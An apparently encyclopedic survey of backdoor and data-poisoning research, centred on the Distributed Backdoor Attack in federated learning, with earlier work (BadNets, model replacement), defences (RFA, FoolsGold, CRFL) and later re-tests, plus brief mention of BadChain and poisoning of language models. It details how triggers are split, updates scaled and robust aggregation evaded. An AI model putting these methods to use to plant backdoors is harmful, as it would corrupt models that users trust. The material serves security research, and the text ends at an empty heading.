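# Backdoor and poisoning research at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, from distributed backdoors in federated learning to BadChain

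## Backdoor attacks and federated learning before 2020

The Distributed Backdoor Attack (DBA) and BadChain are two methods of planting a backdoor in a machine-learning model. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a trigger, which is a pattern, word or phrase chosen by the attacker. On all other inputs, the model works as its users expect. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *DBA*, attacked image and loan classifiers that many participants train together, and split the trigger among several participants. Xiang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *BadChain*, put the backdoor into the worked examples in a language model's prompt, without interfering with the model's training.

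Bo Li of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign (UIUC) is the last author of both the DBA paper and BadChain, and the only author they share. Chulin Xie, then at Zhejiang University, wrote the DBA paper with Li, Keli Huang of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Pin-Yu Chen of IBM Research. BadChain is by Zhen Xiang, Zidi Xiong and Li of UIUC, Fengqing Jiang and Radha Poovendran of the University of Washington, and Bhaskar Ramasubramanian of Western Washington University.

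The attackers in the DBA and BadChain papers have the same goal but nearly opposite powers. A DBA attacker takes part in training, while a BadChain attacker controls only the prompt and never sees the training data or the model's internals. Security researchers record such differences in a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. In a university profile, *Taking the Time to Implement Trust in AI* (Seidlitz, 2023), Li said that no system can be trustworthy against every possible attack, and so "we have to characterize our threat model in a precise way". Much of the disagreement over how dangerous backdoors are arises because researchers assume different threat models.

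### What a backdoor is and where it can enter

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gives the standard example of a backdoor attack. The researchers trained a detector of US traffic signs to classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign whenever a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note appeared on it. The detector averaged 89.3% accuracy on clean images, compared with 90.0% for one trained without the backdoor. It labelled 90.3% of the stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. The researchers then photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it stuck on it, and the detector mislabelled it with 95% confidence.

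An attack that only lowers accuracy would have failed here, because a user who tests the model on clean held-out images will notice the loss. The same test reveals almost nothing wrong with the backdoored stop-sign detector. The US standards institute NIST (2025) separates these two kinds of attack in its taxonomy. An availability breakdown stops people from getting reliable service, while an integrity violation makes the model produce the predictions the attacker wants. Xie and colleagues make the same distinction for federated learning. Attackers known as Byzantine try to keep the model from reaching good accuracy, whereas backdoor attackers need it to do well at both its main task and the hidden one.

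An attacker can insert a backdoor at three points. During training, the attacker can add doctored examples to the data, which is called data poisoning, or submit a doctored update when several parties train one model together. DBA works at this stage. Someone who hosts or supplies a finished model can instead edit its weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. With a language model, the attacker can also alter the prompt, the text that the model receives along with the user's question. BadChain does this and leaves the weights unchanged, so the backdoor lasts only as long as the doctored prompt is in use. Xiang and colleagues took this route because companies offer their leading models through an interface that gives no access to training data or weights. The attacker might be a dishonest prompt-writing service or somebody who intercepts the user's prompt on its way to the model.

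Other sources classify these attacks slightly differently. NIST counts a malicious update as model poisoning rather than data poisoning. *BackdoorLLM* (2024), a benchmark for language models, adds a fourth place, the intermediate activations that a model computes before its answer. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) uses the same four places and gives BadChain as its example of an attack through reasoning steps. It describes data poisoning as the most practical of the four because the attacker needs to control only a small fraction of the data.

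### Two papers from 2017

Gu and colleagues considered a customer who cannot afford to train a large network and pays someone else to do it. The customer sends off a network design and training data, then accepts the returned weights if they are accurate enough on a private test set. The trainer can do anything in between. In *BadNets*, the trainer copied some of the training images, added the trigger to the copies, changed their labels and trained on the originals and copies together. For handwritten digits, one bright pixel in a corner was a sufficient trigger. The researchers tried all 90 pairings of a true digit with a wrong one. Error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network missed the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of the triggered images.

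They also tested persistence, meaning how much of a backdoor survives further training after the attacker has stopped. A user took the backdoored US sign detector and retrained its last layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The new detector scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% with the trigger present, so the backdoor had weakened but not disappeared.

Four months later, *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) dropped most of the strong assumption that the attacker controls all of the training. All five authors, including Bo Li, were at the University of California, Berkeley. Their attacker does not know the model's design or any of its training data, and can only add a small number of labelled examples to it. They imagined an insider on the team that collects photographs for a face-recognition door lock. The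 insider wants the lock to mistake anyone wearing a certain pair of glasses for a colleague with access to the building.

Their main result is that about 50 poisoned images in a training set of about 600,000 gave an attack success rate above 90%, meaning the model gave the attacker's label to more than 90% of inputs containing the trigger. In one version, the attacker blended purple sunglasses into 57 training photographs so faintly that a person would hardly notice them, then used the same glasses at full strength at test time. Accuracy on ordinary faces stayed between 97.5% and 98.0%, compared with 97.83% for a model trained without poisoned images. An outlier filter that discarded the most unusual 5% of the training images removed none of the poisoned ones.

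The result depends heavily on the trigger. With large black-framed glasses in place of the purple ones, the attack using the same 57 images succeeded 7.25% of the time, and the team needed 577 images to get every pattern they tried above 90%. The attack was harder still when real people wore real glasses. For some of the five volunteers who posed in sunglasses, it worked from every angle after 40 poisoned images, but for others it still missed some photographs after 200.

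Comparing the number of poisoned images with 600,000 also makes the attack look slightly more impressive than it was. The training procedure drew an equal number of images of each person in every pass, and the dataset holds fewer than 500 per person on average. The 57 poisoned images were therefore mixed with only a few hundred genuine photographs of the target, which is not a tiny share. Even so, later work found that a small absolute number can be enough at a much larger scale. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens and found that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays roughly the same regardless of dataset size.

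### How a round of federated learning works

Both of the 2017 attacks assume one training set and one trainer. Federated learning has neither. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed it at Google for data such as photographs and typed messages, which are useful for training and too private or too bulky to collect. The data stay on people's phones, and a server coordinates the training. Each phone, or each hospital or bank in other applications, is a client. Training goes in rounds:

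1. The server picks some clients at random and sends them the current shared model.
2. Each of these clients trains the model further on its own data, which gives it a local model.
3. Each client sends back its update, the difference between its local model and the shared one it received.
4. The server averages the updates and adds the result to the shared model. This step is aggregation.

Xie and colleagues write the last step as

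$$G^{t+1} = G^{t} + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(L_i^{t+1} - G^{t}\right)$$

Here $G^t$ stands for all the weights of the shared model at round $t$, and $G^{t+1}$ for the weights after the round. The number of clients that the server picked is $n$, and $L_i^{t+1}$ is the local model of client $i$. The sum adds up the $n$ updates, and dividing by $n$ turns it into an average. The server's learning rate, $\eta$, sets how far the shared model moves along that average. If $\eta$ is 1, the new shared model is simply the mean of the local models; if it is 0.1, the shared model goes a tenth of the way there. (McMahan and colleagues give clients with more data more weight, a refinement that this formula leaves out.)

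The procedure gives the server no access to a client's data, which is the reason for using federated learning, but the updates can still reveal some of that data. McMahan and colleagues concede that with some simple language models, an update would reveal exactly which words a person had typed. Later systems therefore add secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server the combined update and hides the individual ones.

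McMahan and colleagues had left corrupted updates outside the scope of their work. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that secure aggregation helps an attacker, because the server can no longer tell that a malicious update went into the total, let alone who sent it. Secure aggregation also interferes with robust aggregation, the family of rules that limit the influence of unusual or suspiciously similar updates, because these rules normally have to compare one client's update with another's. A server without secure aggregation can make the comparison, but honest clients' data already differ a great deal, so an unusual update may come from someone with unusual photographs.

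### Model replacement

A malicious client in federated learning could poison its own data, train as usual and submit the result. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried this and found it weak, because averaging dilutes the one bad update and later training rounds soon erase what is left. But a client also controls how it trains and what it submits, and their attack, model replacement, exploits this.

Suppose the attacker has trained a model $X$ that does the main task well and contains a backdoor. Submitting $X$ without scaling would move the shared model $G^t$ by only $\frac{\eta}{n}(X - G^t)$. The attacker therefore multiplies the update by $n/\eta$ before sending it, which cancels the server's factor of $\eta/n$ and makes the attacker's contribution the whole of $X - G^t$. Late in training, the honest updates are small and point in different directions, so they roughly cancel out and the new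 shared model is close to $X$. In the team's image experiment, where the server drew 10 of 100 clients in each round, the multiplier was 100.

A single attacker in one round raised accuracy on the backdoor task to almost 100% without reducing accuracy on the main task. The backdoor accuracy then fell gradually. Poisoned data alone had no effect in a single round. An update a hundred times too large stands out to any server that can inspect it, so the team also built a version in which the attacker's training penalises whatever the server would flag as abnormal.

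The triggers were mostly ordinary features of a scene. The image classifier learned to label a car as a bird if the car was green, had racing stripes or stood in front of a striped wall. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call these semantic backdoors, and they work without anyone editing the image. They don't fit neatly into NIST's taxonomy, which describes backdoor attacks as requiring control of both the training data and the test data.

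The best-known result involved word prediction, as on a phone keyboard, and the team treated each of some 80,000 Reddit users as a client. The attacker wanted the model to complete a certain sentence with a certain word, such as "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". According to the paper's introduction, an attacker using model replacement needed eight malicious clients to reach 50% accuracy on the backdoor task, while an attacker who could only poison data needed 400. The results section instead gives 0.01% and 2.5% of clients, which is 8 and about 2,000. Model replacement therefore reduced the number of malicious clients needed by a factor of either 50 or about 250, depending on which passage is right.

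Some of these backdoors faded much faster than others. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suspected that triggers resembling the honest clients' data, such as a common phrase, get overwritten as those clients keep training. They largely avoided this problem in their image experiments, where they gave only the attacker pictures with the trigger feature.

*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019), a reply by Sun and colleagues, including Kairouz and McMahan, let honest clients hold correctly labelled examples of the attacker's targets. In experiments on digits from 3,383 writers, the attack's success depended largely on the fraction of attackers and declined once that fraction fell below 1%. Capping the size of every update mitigated the attack with almost no effect on the main task.

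Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) responded in *Attack of the Tails*, using theory and experiments to argue that federated learning is vulnerable. The DBA paper, which came out between the earlier reply and *Attack of the Tails*, took up a practice that neither side had questioned. Xie and colleagues observed that every malicious client in the existing federated attacks trained on the same full trigger.

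## The Distributed Backdoor Attack of 2020

DBA has the same goal as the earlier federated attacks but changes what each malicious client trains on. The attacker splits a trigger into pieces and gives one piece to each malicious client. Each of these clients adds its piece to some of its training examples, changes their labels to the attacker's target label, and trains on them together with correctly labelled data. The server averages the updates as usual. At test time, the attacker presents the shared model with the full trigger, and the model gives the target label even though no client has trained on the full trigger.

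On images, the full trigger was a group of four short white bars in the top-left corner, arranged in two rows of two, and each of four malicious clients trained on one bar. For handwritten digits, each bar was four pixels wide and one pixel high, and the attack aimed to make the model classify any digit with the trigger as a 2. For loan records, Xie and colleagues used six columns as the trigger, including the numbers of bankruptcies and delinquent accounts. Three malicious clients each took two columns and filled them with values slightly above the highest in the data. The target label was a loan status that applied to only 1,988 of about 2.26 million records.

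### The attacker's objective and powers

Each malicious client $i$ looks for the local weights $w_i$ that maximise a sum of two terms:

$$w_i^* = \arg\max_{w_i}\left(\sum_{j\in S^i_{poi}} P\left[G^{t+1}\left(R(x^i_j,\phi^*_i)\right)=\tau;\,\gamma;\,I\right]+\sum_{j\in S^i_{cln}} P\left[G^{t+1}(x^i_j)=y^i_j\right]\right)$$

The client divides its data into a poisoned part, $S^i_{poi}$, and a clean part, $S^i_{cln}$. Each example $x^i_j$ has a true label $y^i_j$, and $\tau$ is the target label. The function $R$ adds a trigger to an example, and $\phi^*_i$ describes client $i$'s piece of the trigger. The client enlarges its update by a factor of $\gamma$, and $I$ is the number of rounds between one attacker's injection and the next. The first sum is high when the next shared model, $G^{t+1}$, gives the target label to examples with the piece, and the second is high when the model labels clean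 examples correctly.

A client cannot compute $G^{t+1}$, which depends on the other clients' updates. In the experiments, the attackers trained their local models with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, on a mix of poisoned and clean data. Neither sum rewards the model for responding to the full trigger, so the attack works only if the effects of the separate pieces add up when all appear together.

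Xie and colleagues assume an attacker with complete control over the malicious clients. The attacker can change their data, labels, learning rate and number of passes over the data, and can rescale their updates before sending them. It cannot change the server's aggregation rule or interfere with the training and updates of honest clients. The malicious clients have to agree on the trigger pieces and the target label beforehand, but they don't need to communicate during training.

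The experiments also guaranteed that the malicious clients took part in the rounds where the attack needed them, which a real server would not do. Xie and colleagues did this to remove the effect of random selection and quickly see the difference between the attacks.

### Repeated poisoning and single scaled updates

The team tested DBA in two settings. In the first, called Attack A-M, every malicious client takes part in every round and sends an update of ordinary size. Randomly chosen honest clients bring the total to ten. Averaging dilutes each malicious update, so the attack depends on repetition. This setting shows how easily a backdoor enters the shared model. On the image datasets, the attackers waited until accuracy on the main task had levelled off. Poisoning the model from the beginning kept its accuracy low and made it hard to train to convergence.

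In the second setting, Attack A-S, each malicious client sends one poisoned update and scales it up, as in model replacement. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the four DBA attackers did this in rounds 12, 14, 16 and 18, and the single attacker used for comparison did it in round 18. Both attacks therefore finished in the same round, and the researchers could then observe how fast each backdoor faded.

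The enlargement is simple to work out. With $X$ again standing for the attacker's backdoored model, a malicious client submits

$$L_i^{t+1} = G^t + \gamma\,(X - G^t)$$

After the server applies its factor of $\eta/n$, the shared model moves by

$$\frac{\gamma\eta}{n}\,(X - G^t) = \frac{100 \times 0.1}{10}\,(X - G^t) = X - G^t$$

with the values from the image experiments, a scale $\gamma$ of 100, a server learning rate $\eta$ of 0.1 and $n = 10$ clients. One malicious update moves the shared model by its full displacement, all the way from $G^t$ to $X$. Each of the nine honest updates moves it by only a hundredth of its own displacement. On the loan data, which Xie and colleagues found easier to attack, $\gamma$ was 30, so each malicious update moved the model three tenths of the way.

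The definition of $\gamma$ in the paper is upside down. Xie and colleagues print it as $\eta/N$, where $N$ is the total number of clients, and attribute it to Bagdasaryan and colleagues. With 100 clients, that formula would give 0.001 and shrink the update almost to nothing. The formula in the earlier work is $n/\eta$, and the value of 100 fits it. (Bagdasaryan and colleagues also used a factor of 100, but they reached it with $n$ standing for all 100 clients and $\eta$ equal to 1.)

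The same arithmetic explains why the attackers take turns. If all four sent their enlarged updates in one round, the shared model would move by the sum of four full displacements. Xie and colleagues tried this, and the model failed at its main task. When they inject their pieces in separate rounds, each attacker after the first starts from a shared model that has already learned something from the earlier pieces.

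### Results with ordinary averaging

The loan data came from the lending platform Lending Club. Xie and colleagues divided the records by US state among 51 clients, who trained a small network to predict a loan's status. The other three datasets contain images: MNIST, CIFAR-10 with ten classes of animals and vehicles, and Tiny-ImageNet with 200 classes. The team divided the training images in each unevenly among 100 clients, so that clients held different mixtures of classes. Ten clients took part in each round.

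Xie and colleagues compared DBA with a version in which one malicious client trained on the full trigger. They tested both attacks on examples carrying the full trigger, excluding those that already belonged to the target class. They also kept the total number of trigger pixels nearly equal, with the DBA attackers together using 96.4% as many as the single attacker on MNIST and about 99% as many on the other datasets (for the loan data, they counted altered values instead of pixels).

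With repeated poisoning, DBA had the higher attack success rate on all four datasets. It also did so with less regular triggers. In one test, the attackers divided the ICLR conference logo into its four letters, and in another they divided a glasses trigger like the one Chen and colleagues had used against face recognition in 2017.

With single scaled updates, both versions reached a high success rate as soon as the attack was complete, but then diverged. On MNIST, DBA still succeeded 89% of the time after 50 rounds, compared with 21% for the single attacker. On CIFAR-10, the single attacker's success rate dropped sharply and then slowly recovered. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had seen the same effect, and both teams attributed it to the honest clients' high learning rate.

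### RFA and FoolsGold

Xie and colleagues then replaced ordinary averaging with two recent robust aggregation rules. They used only repeated poisoning for these tests because a server can detect an enlarged update more easily.

The first rule, RFA, comes from Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*. It replaces the average of the clients' models with an approximate geometric median, the point $z$ that minimises

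$$g(z) = \sum_{k=1}^{m}\alpha_k\,\lVert z - w_k\rVert$$

where $w_k$ is the model from client $k$, $\alpha_k$ is that client's weight, and the bars denote straight-line distance. One extreme model can pull an average as far as it likes. The geometric median stays near the honest models as long as the corrupted clients hold less than half of the total weight, and four attackers among ten equal clients are within that limit. RFA also avoids the usual conflict between robust rules and secure aggregation, because the server can find the median through a few rounds of secure averaging, at about three times the communication cost.

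Pillutla and colleagues prove an upper bound on the model's loss on its main task. A successful backdoor barely changes that loss, so a model can satisfy the bound and still contain a backdoor. The bound also grows in proportion to $1/(1-2\theta)^2$, where $\theta$ is the weight of the corrupted clients. If four out of ten clients are corrupted, the bound is 25 times as high as with none, other things being equal.

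*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) proposed the second rule, FoolsGold, to defend against an attacker who joins under many false identities, known as sybils. The server adds up each client's updates over the rounds and compares the directions of these totals using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two totals that point the same way. It then lowers the weight of clients whose totals are very similar, because honest clients hold different data and should produce less similar updates than sybils, which share a goal. In the paper's most extreme test, FoolsGold protected a digit classifier with 10 honest clients from 990 sybils.

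DBA did better than the single attacker under both aggregation rules, RFA and FoolsGold. With RFA on Tiny-ImageNet, the single attacker failed completely for at least 80 rounds while DBA succeeded. On the loan data, the single attacker also succeeded, but took more than 20 rounds longer than DBA. With FoolsGold on MNIST, DBA's attack success rate reached 91.55% by round 30, compared with 2.91% for the single attacker.

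To explain these results, Xie and colleagues measured how far each malicious update lay from RFA's median and how much weight FoolsGold gave it. The DBA figures are for a single attacker with one piece of the trigger, except where the weights are summed across attackers.

| Dataset | Distance under RFA: each DBA attacker | Distance under RFA: single attacker | Weight under FoolsGold: DBA attackers combined | Weight under FoolsGold: single attacker |
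|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan data | 0.71 to 0.75 | 0.81 | 1.18 | 0.98 |
| MNIST | 1.03 to 1.48 | 2.57 | 3.98 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 148 to 175 | 196 | 1.82 | 0.79 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 43 to 397 | 431 | 2.35 | 0.99 |

The paper's explanation for DBA's success against RFA is that DBA updates lie closer to the median than those of a centralized attack, so RFA gives them more weight. The distances measured on MNIST fit this explanation well. On the loan data, the difference in distance is small compared with the reported spread of about 0.5 in each measurement.

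They point out that under FoolsGold, the weights of several attackers can add up to more than the weight of one, even after the rule has reduced them. FoolsGold did reduce them on three of the datasets, but on MNIST all four DBA attackers and the single attacker kept practically their full weight. FoolsGold therefore cannot be the reason that the single attacker reached only 2.91%. Fung and colleagues had already reported that their rule cannot tell a lone attacker from an honest client. The MNIST result, the most striking against a defence, thus compares four attackers with one, all at practically full weight. It does show that FoolsGold failed to recognise four clients with a common goal, the kind of group it was designed to detect.

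The appendix adds two stricter rules, Multi-Krum and Bulyan, which discard outlying updates. The single attacker failed against both on every dataset. DBA had some success against Multi-Krum on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, and against Bulyan on CIFAR-10 only.

### How the pieces combine

Xie and colleagues found that the full trigger worked better than any single piece, although the model had seen only pieces in training. They examined this with Grad-CAM, a method that shades the parts of an image according to how much they contributed to a prediction. When they added one bar of the trigger at a time to a handwritten 4, the model still classified it as a 4, and the heat maps did not highlight the corner with the bar. When all four bars were present, the model classified the digit as a 2, and the heat map was brightest over the trigger. The same happened with an 8 and a 5. These three examples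 come from one model at one point in training, so they illustrate the effect but don't establish how weak the pieces usually are.

For the loan data, the team approximated the network with a decision tree and ranked the 91 columns by their importance to the tree's first decision. The six columns in the trigger scored between 1 and 8 out of 100 in a clean model and between 28 and 82 after the attack, so the shared model had learned to rely on columns that otherwise have little influence.

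The layout of the pieces strongly affected the attack's success. When the researchers moved the four bars to the four corners of the image, the success rate was low on all three image datasets, both immediately after the last injection and many rounds later. They suggest, but did not test, that convolutional layers, which process an image in small neighbourhoods, could not connect pieces so far apart. Bars with no gap between them worked on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, but that backdoor did not last as long.

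Moving the whole trigger towards the middle of the image also weakened the attack. Honest clients need those pixels to recognise the object, so their training soon overwrites whatever the attacker has attached to them. On MNIST, a trigger in the top-left corner scored 91.57% after 40 rounds, and one near the centre scored 1.45%. The paper labels these figures main-task accuracy, but they are almost certainly attack success rates, since guessing among ten digits would be about 10% accurate. The loan data showed the same pattern, with a success rate after 20 rounds of 85.72% for a trigger made from unimportant columns and 0% for one made from important columns.

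The other ablations mostly showed trade-offs. A larger scale factor made the backdoor stronger and more persistent but reduced the shared model's accuracy in the round of the attack, to 2.75% on Tiny-ImageNet at a factor of 110. Bigger pieces helped up to a point. The number of rounds between injections had an optimum on MNIST and the loan data but hardly mattered on the other two datasets. Poisoning more of each training batch helped at first and then ruined the model. When the MNIST attackers poisoned every image, the shared model classified every digit as a 2, which gave an attack success rate of 100% and an accuracy of about 10%. How unevenly the data were spread among clients made little difference under ordinary averaging. Under RFA and FoolsGold, DBA succeeded more easily on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet when clients' data differed more, because a malicious update stood out less.

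### Four attackers against one

Xie and colleagues matched the total number of trigger pixels in their main comparison, but not the number of attackers. DBA used four malicious clients on the image datasets and three on the loan data, while the single-attacker baseline used one. On MNIST, each DBA attacker poisoned 20 images in a batch of 64, the same number as the single attacker, and added a quarter of the trigger to each. The pixel totals were therefore about equal, but DBA had roughly four times as many poisoned images. With repeated poisoning, it also contributed four malicious updates per round instead of one. Because DBA both split the trigger and added attackers, the main results cannot separate the two effects.

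The appendix goes part of the way towards a fairer test. Using scaled updates, the single attacker injected its full trigger as many times as there were DBA attackers, with proportionally fewer poisoned examples each time. Xie and colleagues arranged this in two ways:

- They cut the share of poisoned examples in each batch, on MNIST from 20 in 64 to 5 in 64. DBA did better on the loan data and MNIST, and the single attacker did better on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet.
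- They kept that share the same and gave the attacker only a fraction of its local data for each injection. DBA was more persistent on all three image datasets, and they report no result for the loan data.

They call the first arrangement "not a totally fair comparison" because one malicious client may attack several times, while each DBA client attacks only once. They also suggest that repeated scaling has a larger effect on complex networks, such as those they used for CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. The objection is reasonable when judging what a single compromised client can do, but it matters less when judging whether splitting the trigger helps, because an attacker with four clients could give all of them the full trigger.

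In a footnote, Xie and colleagues say that an attacker using the full trigger can poison several clients, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues had discussed, but they did not compare that attack with DBA. In *SoK*, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) identify it as the missing baseline and, based on their own experiments, attribute most of DBA's advantage to the additional attackers.

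## Defences and new tests of the distributed attack, 2021 to 2026

Nobody published the missing comparison until six years after the DBA paper appeared. In the meantime, three of the paper's four authors worked on a defence. *CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) presented the first federated training method with certified robustness against backdoors, meaning a proof that no attack within a stated size can change a prediction. RFA and FoolsGold have no such proof.

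### CRFL and RAB

CRFL changes only what the server does. After each aggregation, the server treats the shared model's weights as one long vector and, if the vector exceeds a set length, shrinks it to that length. This step is called clipping. The server then adds a little random noise to every weight and sends the noisy model to the clients for the next round. At test time, the server makes 1,000 noisy copies of the final model, and each copy predicts a label for the input. The system returns the most common label, or abstains if no label is clearly ahead.

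If an attack shifts the model's weights by only a small amount compared with the noise, noisy copies of the attacked model closely resemble noisy copies of a clean one, and a majority vote in each group gives the same label. Clipping is necessary because noise of a fixed size would hardly affect a model with very large weights.

Suppose that $m$ identical attackers strike in the same round. The largest trigger that the proof covers, called the certified radius, is then

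$$r = \frac{\sigma}{m\,L\,a}\sqrt{\frac{-\ln\left(1-(\sqrt{p_A}-\sqrt{p_B})^2\right)}{2K}}$$

The size of a trigger is the straight-line distance between an example with it and the same example without it. The noise level is $\sigma$. The leading label gets at least a share $p_A$ of the votes, and the runner-up gets at most $p_B$. $L$ measures how strongly a change in the training data can affect the training steps. Each attacker's leverage, $a$, is the product of its weight in the average, its scale factor, its number of local training steps, its learning rate and its share of poisoned examples. $K$ starts at 1 and can shrink as honest rounds follow the attack.

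In the MNIST experiment, one attacker among 20 clients scaled its update by 10 and poisoned 5% of its examples, and the noise level was 0.01. With vote shares of 70% and 10%, the formula gives a radius of about 1.29. Four such attackers would reduce it to 0.32. Xie and colleagues used a trigger with a size of only 0.1. A single white bar from DBA's MNIST trigger changes four pixels from 0 to 1, which gives it a size of 2, so the proof does not cover it in this example even with one attacker.

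The certificate guarantees that the vote gives the same label as it would have if the attackers had trained on clean data, but that label can still be wrong. The proof assumes a convex and smooth loss, which rules out deep networks, and the team tested only logistic regression. It also assumes that every attacker poisons once, in the same round, while DBA attackers take turns or poison repeatedly. To compute $r$, the server would need to know how many attackers there are and how they behave. In the experiments, longer honest training did not increase the largest certified radius, because the clipping limit was hundreds of times the noise level and kept $K$ at practically 1.

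Li had already worked on a certificate for ordinary training, with one dataset and one trainer. In *RAB*, Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020) add noise to the training data instead of the weights. They make many noisy copies of the training set, train a classifier on each copy and let the classifiers vote. If the triggers in the training data are small enough, the vote on an input is the same as it would be without those triggers, even when the input itself contains one. The limit applies to all poisoned examples together, so 100 copies of a trigger count ten times as much as one. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that training so many deep networks takes a lot of computation. CRFL avoids this by training one model and making noisy copies of it at the end.

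In *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning*, Fang and Chen (2023) tested CRFL on deep networks, where its proof does not apply. With light noise, CRFL stopped DBA on Tiny-ImageNet but failed against their own newer attack. Adding enough noise to stop the newer attack in most rounds cut the model's accuracy by nearly half compared with ordinary averaging. Fang and Chen still recommended CRFL, along with Bulyan, to users who can accept some loss of accuracy.

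### DBA with random selection of clients

Fang and Chen also considered it unrealistic to guarantee that malicious clients take part in every round, and let the server pick clients at random. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) did the same in *BackFed*, a benchmark of 14 attacks and 17 defences. The attacker controlled 10% of the clients, and these clients poisoned the model whenever the server picked them during a 300-round period. The researchers compared DBA with an attack in which every malicious client used the same full trigger, and kept the number of trigger pixels equal.

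Under ordinary averaging on CIFAR-10, DBA's attack success rate was 37.8% over the last 30 rounds of the attack, compared with 58.2% for the fixed trigger. On FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters grouped by writer, the rates were 0.2% for DBA and 65.2% for the fixed trigger. The fixed trigger also succeeded more often under six of the seven robust aggregation rules tested on CIFAR-10. With RFA, DBA reached 61.6% and the fixed trigger 81.0%; with FoolsGold, the rates were 22.6% and 86.5%.

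Dao and colleagues attribute DBA's weakness to timing. With random selection, the pieces reach the server in different rounds and their effects no longer build up. When the researchers restored a schedule like the original, DBA's success and persistence increased.

Timing probably isn't the whole explanation. The server picked about one malicious client per round on CIFAR-10 and about three on FEMNIST, yet DBA did far worse on FEMNIST. A DBA client also adds only part of the trigger to each poisoned image, so the model receives a weaker signal from the same number of images.

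### Separating the split from the extra attackers

Lian and colleagues ran three versions of the attack with the same clients, data and order of client selection:

- one attacker with the full trigger
- four attackers with the full trigger
- four attackers with one piece each

If $S$ is the attack success rate, the DBA paper's comparison measured the sum of two effects:

$$S_{4,\text{pieces}} - S_{1,\text{full}} = \left(S_{4,\text{full}} - S_{1,\text{full}}\right) + \left(S_{4,\text{pieces}} - S_{4,\text{full}}\right)$$

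The first bracket is the effect of adding attackers, and the second is the effect of splitting the trigger. Both contain $S_{4,\text{full}}$, which the DBA paper did not measure.

The trigger followed DBA's compact layout of four bars. In the main setting, the server picked 10 of 100 clients at random each round. The attack lasted 200 rounds, and then only honest clients trained for another 100. The table gives attack success rates, averaged over five random seeds, at the end of the attack and after the honest rounds.

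| Dataset and network | One attacker, full trigger | Four attackers, full trigger | Four attackers, one piece each |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51.5%, then 17.2% | 87.0%, then 53.2% | 86.4%, then 43.6% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 46.3%, then 23.7% | 81.1%, then 60.8% | 75.4%, then 44.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected network | 63.9%, then 62.3% | 97.8%, then 96.1% | 99.4%, then 98.2% |
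| MNIST, small convolutional network | 41.5%, then 18.4% | 92.0%, then 67.3% | 36.0%, then 29.0% |

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the kind of comparison used in the DBA paper would show a gain of 34.9 points at the end of the attack. Adding attackers contributed 35.5 points, while splitting the trigger reduced the gain by 0.6 points.

The study comprises 875 training runs in total. With updates of ordinary size, adding attackers increased success for every seed in all 30 comparisons, with average gains of 7.5 to 83.4 points. The largest gain came from comparing 14 attackers with one; with four attackers, the largest average gain was 64.6 points. When the split and unsplit triggers had equal tuning, splitting changed average success by −16.5 to +18.5 points.

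The MNIST row lies outside that range because the tuning favoured the full trigger. Lian and colleagues chose the number of passes attackers make over their local data by testing attackers with the full trigger. Two passes were enough for the full trigger but often too few for the pieces. With six passes, the pieces did better than the full trigger on the small convolutional networks, by 0.8 to 8.7 points on average. Too little local training may also explain why DBA failed on FEMNIST in BackFed, where the model was another small convolutional network for greyscale characters.

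They also tested the timing explanation by having all four attackers take part in every round of a 20-round attack. On the small MNIST network, the pieces trailed the full trigger by 53.6 points, compared with 56.1 under random selection. On Fashion-MNIST, with the same type of network, the gap narrowed from 53.8 to 20.5 points. Guaranteed participation helps DBA in some cases, but it did not give the compact split a clear advantage over the same attackers using the full trigger.

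An image with only a piece of the trigger has fewer trigger pixels. To account for this, the researchers also gave four attackers the full trigger but a quarter as many poisoned images. The compact split did better than this version in some tests and worse in others.

### The scaled setting

Lian and colleagues partly replicated DBA's setting with single enlarged updates, on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. They used the same effective scale as the DBA paper but different learning rates, and the attackers took turns in rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7. Average success rates were between 90% and 98% after the last injection. They then measured persistence after 100 honest rounds:

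- Four attackers with pieces retained 8.5 points more than one attacker who had injected the full trigger once. This reproduces the advantage that the DBA paper reported.
- Four attackers with the full trigger retained 22.8 points more than the same single attacker.
- One attacker who injected the full trigger four times came within 6.1 points of the four attackers with the full trigger.

The four attackers that each used a piece of the trigger finished 12.8 points behind the four that used the full trigger. A single client injecting four times was therefore about 7 points ahead of DBA's four clients. This suggests that DBA's advantage in this setting came from the number of injections, and that an attacker with one compromised client could get most of it by repeating the attack.

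The 8.5-point and 22.8-point differences each come from four seeds, because one single-attacker run broke down. The replication also leaves out MNIST, where the DBA paper reported a wide gap in persistence.

### Conflicts with the DBA paper

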